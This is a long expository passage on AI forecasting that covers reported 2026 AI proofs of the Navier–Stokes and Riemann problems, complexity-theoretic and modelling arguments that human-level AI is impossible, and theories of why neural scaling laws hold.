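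Mayland said he didn't know whether benchmark scores were a useful guide. The prize problems seemed to need very long periods of deep thought, but he noted that tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for machines. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, so the question became whether Hassabis was a serious person. Mayland also thought very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040. His final forecast was 40% for 2030, twice the expert median, and he guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

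### What happened in 2026

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can blow up, meaning that it reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Institute accepts either a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, or an example of a breakdown, which may involve a smooth outside force.

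OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes such an example. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown. Several terms in the equations must grow enormous yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

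This left open whether a fluid with no outside force could also blow up. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof that it can.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is also a Millennium Prize Problem. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Riemann conjectured that all of these points, except a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

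Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. That is likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

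Three months earlier, Claude had tried the same problem and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that the attempt had instead raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That could be right about the mathematics, since a better bound of this kind may well bring a full proof no nearer. But the result was also evidence about what the next model might do, because Claude had beaten a longstanding bound while attempting something harder.

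### How much people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose the problems and told some groups of AI agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents worked out the mathematics, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

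The agents also built on a human strategy. In a 2021 dissertation and later work with Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine an endless series of well-behaved flows so that the result blows up. The force needed for each flow was smooth, but the combined force was not, so the method did not quite meet the Clay Institute's conditions. The AI systems found a way to keep the combined force smooth. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

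Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. He also says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work. On the day of the announcement, however, it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

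It is harder to say who did what in the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he had found it "working with Claude", and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By an ordinary standard, AI clearly gave substantial help in both cases, though in neither did it work alone, given only the name of the problem.

### Why the 2027 forecast can still come out as "no"

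Under the panel's question, the Navier–Stokes problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution. A two-year wait from September 2026 would end in September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", although AI had the ability in 2026. The answer for 2030 could be "yes" or "no". The institute took more than seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay here would last until late 2033. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

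The wording of the question greatly affects which forecasters look accurate. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score 0.0004 on the question as written. If the question had been whether AI would find a solution by 2027, the same 2% would have scored 0.96, close to the worst possible, though he wouldn't have given 2% to that question. Many of the doubters also mentioned the two-year rule, so the low figures for 2027 don't simply reflect doubts about AI.

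The 2040 figures are more informative, because a two-year wait matters little over fifteen years. Experts who gave 30% or less for 2040 were mostly doubting the technology, or at least the pace of progress. If the institute recognises one of the solutions by then, that outcome will have been 2.7 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%. That would be evidence for the optimists, but it would be a single event, and some of them may have been right by luck.

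### Which reasons held up

The claim that AI would need entirely new architectures was a poor prediction. OpenAI's agents wrote text, ran code and exchanged messages, which is close to what the optimists had described. In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents found the proof before another model translated it into Lean, so the use of Lean gives little support to some doubters, who had hoped for systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. Defining "new architecture" broadly enough to include 10,000 cooperating agents would make the claim too vague to help forecasters.

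These doubters had only the fact that nobody could explain how a system trained largely on existing text would come up with the necessary ideas, and no theorem about what language models cannot prove. Even now that AI has the ability, nobody can explain it much better. This suggests that an explanation was never likely to come before the ability, so its absence in 2025 should have lowered anyone's estimate only slightly.

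The specialist who said that AI applies known techniques was partly right even about the Navier–Stokes proof, which extended a method that two people had invented. But the specialist wrongly assumed that such a system could produce only easy results. Some of the hardest problems may be a few difficult steps beyond known techniques, and nobody can tell which ones until somebody takes those steps.

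Base rates failed because they measured progress per year before AI could do the work, when the number of specialists limited how much got done. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. That is an upper limit, since the effort started with fewer agents, and an agent may get less done in an hour than a mathematician.

Benchmark trends pointed in the right direction but were not enough to predict when AI would solve famous open problems. Doubters were right that solving a Millennium Prize Problem is much harder than winning an Olympiad medal, but they misjudged how long AI would take to progress from one to the other.

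Hassabis's statement turned out to be surprisingly good evidence. The year and a half he gave in January 2025 ended in July 2026, and press reports had identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, so he was off by about two months, although a rival company solved it first. His statement was more informative than general optimism because he named a period and described specific work. But one success doesn't make laboratories' announcements reliable, and people inside them can also expect too little. OpenAI put its agents to work on all six open problems a week before it announced its result, and its researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), "We didn't expect it to solve any".

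The optimists' point about checking has held up best. A computer can verify a proof that no person could have written, so AI can search on a huge scale and discard its mistakes. Most other fields have no such checker, so the optimists' success in mathematics supports only limited conclusions about those fields.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it passed 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

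De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further. They define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and conclude that AI hasn't produced one. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want, since a good proof often supplies methods for other problems. But adopting it doesn't make the hypothesis any less certain, and number theorists can now drop the "if" from their many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The complaint is a good reason to doubt how much mathematicians have learned so far, but not to doubt that AI can solve such problems.

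It may also be temporary. In October 2026, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that only keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they could lie. Human experts did work through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two then began rewriting it step by step.

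Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should give more credit for this kind of work, and less for being first, so that a result ends up with "its right proof rather than its first proof". The work has hardly begun for the Riemann hypothesis. Until somebody does it, nobody will know whether Claude found a new idea or a very long argument built from old ones.

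## Proofs that human-level AI is impossible, and the argument that physics allows it

AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but mathematics is a small part of what people do with their minds. Some researchers think they can show that machines will not be able to do the rest. One group argues that no method of training could produce a human-like system in a realistic amount of time, while Landgrebe and Smith argue that no method of any kind could. Many of their opponents reply that the brain is a physical object, so a computer must be able to do whatever the brain does.

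### The Ingenia theorem

The argument about training comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume that the examples contain no errors, that Ingenia can use any present or future learning method, and that a suitable program exists.

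The standard is also very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones a person might show in situation s. Ingenia needs a program A, short enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations drawn at random. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If people might do any of five things out of a possible 1,000, guessing works 0.5% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method may even fail on most attempts.

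Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and prove that it is NP-hard, so a quick method for it would also give quick methods for a huge family of problems, including thousands that nobody has managed to solve quickly. A method is quick in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method, though nobody has proved it.

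The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits labels every string correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that deciding which is true is NP-hard. Although the two cases are very different, finding the perfect program can be like guessing a password, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

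Now suppose Ingenia had a quick method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run Ingenia's method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on new strings and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

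If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method will almost certainly produce a program that does better than guessing within a reasonable number of attempts. If none exists, no program will do noticeably better than guessing. Ingenia's method could therefore be used to tell the two cases apart quickly, which is an NP-hard problem. Nearly all theorists believe that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, and if they are right, no such method can exist.

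Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gets exponentially many situations wrong. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This second claim has the same weakness as Bender and Koller's "sufficiently sensitive test" for the octopus.

### Human behaviour, or any data at all

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the proof, which is that the strings and labels in that procedure have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on Hirahara's strings. It then could not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if AI-by-Learning means learning from every kind of data that a computer could generate quickly. No quick method can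 do that, but theorists already knew in the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and too hard to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. Every step would still hold if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs". The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would also show that no program could learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of each picture's pixels.

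A problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. It is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if no condition involves more than two variables. The general result therefore doesn't prove that a particular list is hard, just as a theorem about all data doesn't prove that human behaviour is hard to learn.

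Any one fixed pattern of behaviour has a quick learner, a machine that has the right program built in and ignores the examples. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that the right program exists. Learning can therefore be intractable only for a large family of possible patterns, never for human behaviour alone. The theorem doesn't address the difficulty of finding a learner with enough of the answer built in, which may be the real obstacle.

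Inductive bias is a milder way to build in part of the answer, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs some. Suppose a function gives 0 or 1 for each of eight possible inputs, and a learner has seven of the answers. Two functions fit those answers, one giving 0 for the last input and the other giving 1. If all functions are equally likely, every learner is right about the last input half the time. The same holds for any number of unseen inputs, so no learner beats any other when averaged over all functions. But photographs and conversations are a tiny, very regular part of all possible data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, a bias that suits photographs. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find a comparably good bias for human behaviour, but nobody has proved that they can't.

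Children already have a method for learning to act like other people. Van Rooij and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is computation, and they let Ingenia use any method at all, so the way a child learns is one of the available methods. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no child could learn to act like other people even slightly better than by blind guessing. Children do have advantages over Ingenia, since they can ask questions, try things out, and rely on biases inherited from a very long process of evolution. Their success therefore doesn't show that engineers can find such a method, but it is a strong reason to doubt that the theorem rules one out.

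Guerzhoy (2026) applies the argument to evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so in Guerzhoy's view anyone who thinks no physical process could do this in a reasonable time must believe either that an exponentially unlikely event happened here or that NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. This goes a little too far in the other direction, because NP-hardness describes how the computation needed grows across an infinite family of problems, and evolution solved only one of them, with a whole planet and billions of years to do it.

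Language models are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Writing is human behaviour, and guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gets the next token in a text right about once in 50,000 tries. Language models do far better, yet van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard they set. The theorem concerns situations of unlimited length, so success on texts of ordinary length doesn't count against it. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that matches people in every situation short enough to come up in a human life.

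The gap between worst cases and everyday ones also appears elsewhere. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI has brought most of the benefits people expected from fast algorithms for NP-hard problems, while encryption remains unbroken. Cryptographers design encryption to be hard for anyone to break, but most practical problems weren't designed to be hard.

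### The reply and the 2026 restatement

According to Guerzhoy, the closest van Rooij comes to an answer is that the proof covers only data that a computer could generate quickly, not completely arbitrary data. Human behaviour would be data of this kind if thinking is efficient computation. But the output of a cryptographic hash function is also data of this kind, and the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can practically work backwards. Showing that human behaviour belongs to a class with some unlearnable members doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

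A defender might say that people can scramble messages this way with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the working on paper. If they don't, the failure to learn isn't interesting, because no human observer could predict the scrambled messages either.

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, whose main text doesn't address the objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The theorem can't support this claim, because it describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complex but doesn't give the amount required at any particular level of complexity. *Complexity no Bar to AI*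 criticizes arguments of this type in general on the same grounds, saying that they ignore constant factors and extra resources.

Some of the wording became more cautious before publication. The preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human behaviour in any reliable way, while the published article says that they "cannot realistically approximate" it reliably *across all domains*. A footnote in the preprint also accepts that AI may match people on well-defined tasks. This is a large concession, since many such tasks together could make up much of the work people do.

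### Complex systems and the losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the limits of mathematical modelling, not from complexity theory. They distinguish what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which evolve, depend on their context and constantly exchange energy with their surroundings. They hold that a person is a complex system, that mathematics can model such systems only partially, and that a computer can't reproduce behaviour that nobody can model. In their October 2026 restatement, the formal part of this argument rests on ergodicity.

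A process is ergodic if its average over time in one history equals its average across many parallel histories. Throwing a die is ergodic, because one person who throws it 1,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 1,000 people who each throw it once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow from Ole Peters a gamble that is not ergodic. Each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round.

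Over two rounds, a player who starts with $100 ends with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three players in four lose money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few players with enormous winnings account for the high average, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are deeply non-ergodic. A low training error is a good guide to later performance only if later data come from the same distribution as the training data, and they hold that this condition always fails for human behaviour.

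Non-ergodic processes can be easy to model, though, as the calculations about the gamble show. Or suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and then tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over many such histories is 50% heads, but no single history averages 50%, so the process isn't ergodic. A learner that knows about the two coins can still predict it well. Three heads in a row are 729 times as probable with the first coin as with the second, so after seeing them the learner can keep predicting heads and be right about 90% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith say that their simple gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, their argument that those systems are impossible to model must rely on some property besides non-ergodicity.

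Changing data are a real problem for machine learning, but Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument shows only that success isn't guaranteed, not that machine learning must fail. They also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. So at least one physical system copes with such processes, presumably without an exact model of the world.

### From exact models to equal performance

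A machine might match what people can do even if nobody can model a person exactly. Rapaport (2024) argues this in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case. Landgrebe and Smith assume that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain in software. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies the internal steps of a process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. AGI needs at most a simulation, and not of anyone in particular, because people's abilities vary widely and a machine's would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

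According to the book, for example, self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, and no such proof is available for complex systems. But human drivers don't have that reliability either. Rapaport says we should instead ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if they have some that a human would have avoided. People also manage with partial models of the world, and leaving out detail can help. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas in the balloon would fly worse than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure.

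Rapaport also finds that the book uses "cannot" sometimes to mean that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and sometimes to mean that no such method could exist. The book claims the second and compares it to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but it supplies no proof of that kind. Instead, it argues from ignorance, on the grounds that complex systems don't suit "any known type of mathematical model", and adds an appeal to authority, saying that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith are franker about this step in the 2026 restatement, writing that "we do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required.

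Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. This is a fair objection to a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that anyone has a method that would work. He establishes that an imperfect model might be good enough for AGI, but leaves open how good the model must be and whether anyone can build it.

One of the book's more specific claims was that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. That claim has held up poorly. The book came out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rapaport says that ChatGPT arguably does produce such responses, though he denies that it understands anything.

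Landgrebe and Smith reply to successes like this by criticizing the tests. Besides the flaws in SWE-bench, they cite a newer version, SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it came out, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, while comparable models solved over 70% of those on the older test. They admit that the new problems are also longer and harder. When testers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score.

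All this is good evidence that scores have overstated what models can do, but models have kept improving on tests designed to prevent leaks. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that inflated scores are not evidence that the abilities are absent. They still predict that constantly renewed tests will expose machines, because machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training material. They published this in October 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that couldn't have been in any training data, because nobody had found it before.

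Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a logic system because it has fixed rules, while their thesis concerns open-ended environments. This answer would defend the thesis but not the prediction about new sequences of tokens. The most important evidence would then come from comparing AI with humans at tasks such as driving, negotiating or running a business.

### The argument from physics

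The opposite argument starts from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Alonzo Church and Turing had argued in 1936 that a simple idealised machine can carry out any calculation a person can do by following rules. Deutsch went further and claimed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it, and the simulation would respond to everything just as the brain does.

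Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. This is true, but the conjecture is plausible, and they give no example of a physical process that violates it. They also object that even a perfect simulation of a brain would follow only one of the brain's possible histories, and would be no better than the brain at predicting an open world. This objection is weak because a person also has only one history, and we call people intelligent without requiring them to predict the world perfectly.

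Their better objection is that nobody could obtain the starting state of a brain, and that even if somebody did, the simulation would take impractical computing resources. An ordinary computer would need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to describe the exact quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible states each. A quantum computer wouldn't have to store all those numbers, but it would still need at least roughly as many working parts as there are particles to simulate. Most people who cite the principle assume instead that a much coarser model of the brain would do. They may well be right, but that is a claim about which details of the brain matter, and Deutsch's principle doesn't settle it.

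Other optimists appeal to universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. In a network with a single input, for example, a hidden unit can act as a switch that turns on once the input passes some value. Adding one switch and subtracting another that turns on slightly later produces a narrow block that is on only between the two values. Enough of these blocks, with the right heights, can approximate any continuous curve.

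The same construction also shows that the theorem is a poor guide to how big a network needs to be. With ten blocks for each input, a function of two inputs needs 100 blocks, and a function of the 1,024 dots in a small grey picture needs 10¹⁰²⁴, so the network in the theorem may be far too big to build. Real networks classify small pictures well with a few million weights, because the pictures have structure that the theorem doesn't take into account.

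Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function, while the right thing to say in a conversation keeps changing. This objection is weaker, since the function can take the whole conversation so far as its input. Guerzhoy concludes more usefully in the 2026 paper that if networks can represent almost anything, the serious question is what they can learn from an amount of data that someone could collect. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments depend on this question, even when they seem to be about a more fundamental one.

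The brain is better evidence than either theorem. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't need exotic physics or vast amounts of energy. This makes it very hard to maintain that people could not, even in principle, build something with such intelligence. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel wrote in 2007 that AGI, unlike a perpetual motion machine, "appears by all known science to be quite possible". The comparison is sound because only the perpetual motion machine would break known laws of physics.

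But the brain shows only that a physical system can have human-level abilities. It doesn't show how to build one, whether training on text will produce the same abilities, what the training would cost, or when anyone will succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." They are right to use this against people who treat AGI as inevitable because thinking is computation, even though their own theorem doesn't show that AGI is unachievable.

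The argument from physics is least useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle every problem to which people had applied their minds. The brain was known to be a physical system then too, so anyone could have used the same argument to claim that Simon was right.

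## Whether scaling laws will go on holding

People who forecast when AI will match the brain often turn to scaling laws, because the brain's existence gives no indication of the date. These laws are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of small models and extend to larger ones. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computing power. Some of their curves covered a more than ten-million-fold increase in scale. Companies have since spent many billions of dollars on the assumption that bigger models would keep getting better, although there is no accepted explanation of why the curves exist or how far they extend.

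### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights (parameters), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

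The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 1.81 for ten times as many of each.

| Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with the floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

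Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row needs a hundred times as much computation as the one above it. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the gap between the loss and the floor. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a choice among about 6.9 equally likely tokens, 1.81 to about 6.1, and the floor to about 5.4.

Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large but to use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model in the first row of the table, which needs about the same computing power as Gopher. They named it Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.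 Loss had kept falling with scale, as Kaplan's team predicted, but their advice put too much of the added computing power into model size and too little into data.

The constants also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The original team also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and it probably had fewer than 500.

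The revised constants give the first two models in the table losses of 1.97 and 1.89. The revised floor is 1.82, so if it is right, no model of any size could reach the 1.81 that the original constants give for the second model. The practical advice still holds, though. The revised constants imply about 20 tokens per weight, which is what Chinchilla had, whereas the original ones implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the computing budget if a and b are nearly equal.

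### Why loss might follow a power law

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that data vary in far fewer independent ways than their size suggests. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but if only the lighting and the angle of the head change, a few numbers describe every picture. The network in effect divides the range of possible inputs into small regions and uses a straight-line approximation in each. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the width of every region takes 2ᵈ times as many regions, and so 2ᵈ times as many weights. It also cuts the error to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. The loss above the floor therefore falls in proportion to N to the power −4/d, where N is the number of weights. Cutting this loss to a sixteenth takes sixteen times as many weights if d is 4, and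 about 10¹⁵ times as many if d is 50.

On this account, the law stops holding when a model starts to overfit a limited data set, or when only unpredictable noise is left. It might break down earlier if further progress depended on variation so slight that only a much larger network could use it. Sharma and Kaplan expect the range of sizes over which the law holds to grow exponentially with d. That suggests the law will hold over a wide range of sizes for language, but not where it will end.

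The theory did well on small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where the experimenters could control d. It did worse on language. The measured exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but measurements inside a GPT-style model gave at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, so the mismatch doesn't refute their theory, but the theory can't predict the exponent for language. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) later extended the idea from the size of the model to the amount of data.

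A different explanation, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills. It assumes that a model learns the most frequently used skills first, and that skill frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Suppose the share of tokens that depend on the kth skill is proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the first 10 skills then lacks the skills needed for about 6% of tokens, and one that has learned the first 100 lacks those needed for about 0.6%. In language, the loss falls much more slowly. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, learning ten times as many skills would still leave 83% of the reducible loss.

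If they are right, the law continues for as long as there are more skills to learn and their frequencies keep to the power law. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reaches a similar condition by another route. When data follow a power law, a larger model can always pick up one more weak pattern. Nobody knows how many skills lie behind human writing.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how a small model's weights affected each prediction. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the difference is within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. They concede that most tokens improve gradually over several model sizes, so a smooth process might explain the data more simply. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory predicts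 the exponent for model size accurately but usually gives too low an exponent for training steps. Frequency may not determine the order of learning, since *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes work in which models learn simple skills first because harder ones depend on them.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (January 2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The loss still fell as a power law, although nothing in the data follows one. Skills with power-law frequencies might still explain scaling in language, but scaling can happen without them. A sceptic therefore can't assume that scaling must stop where the power law in the data stops.

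The most precise test so far concerns how loss falls as the amount of training data grows. According to Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, no earlier theory could predict the exponent of this relationship for any modern language model trained on real text. They calculate it from two properties of the text. One, γ, describes how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model takes in more of the preceding text. The other, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. With more data, a model can detect weaker links and so use text further back. The loss above the floor then falls in proportion to the amount of data to the power −γ/(2β). If γ were 0.3 and β were 1, a hundred times as much data would let the model use ten times as much preceding text and would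 halve that loss.

This prediction closely matched the results for small models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles, although Cagnetta and colleagues had not fitted it to the loss curves. It also implies that more data stops helping if the model can't take in enough text at once to use the long-range links. Developers can fix this by letting the model read more text at once. But the formula doesn't cover model size, and the tests involved models far smaller than those in commercial use.

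*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers another explanation for scaling with model size, based on how networks pack many concepts into few dimensions, and its predictions match four families of open models. Several theories produce similar curves, so the curves alone give little reason to prefer one. As late as October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob wrote in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings".

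### Two conclusions from the same gap

Arguments from ignorance are weak grounds for predicting whether scaling will continue. An optimist can make one by expecting more scaling because no theory predicts its end, and a sceptic can make one by expecting a plateau because no theory guarantees that scaling will continue.

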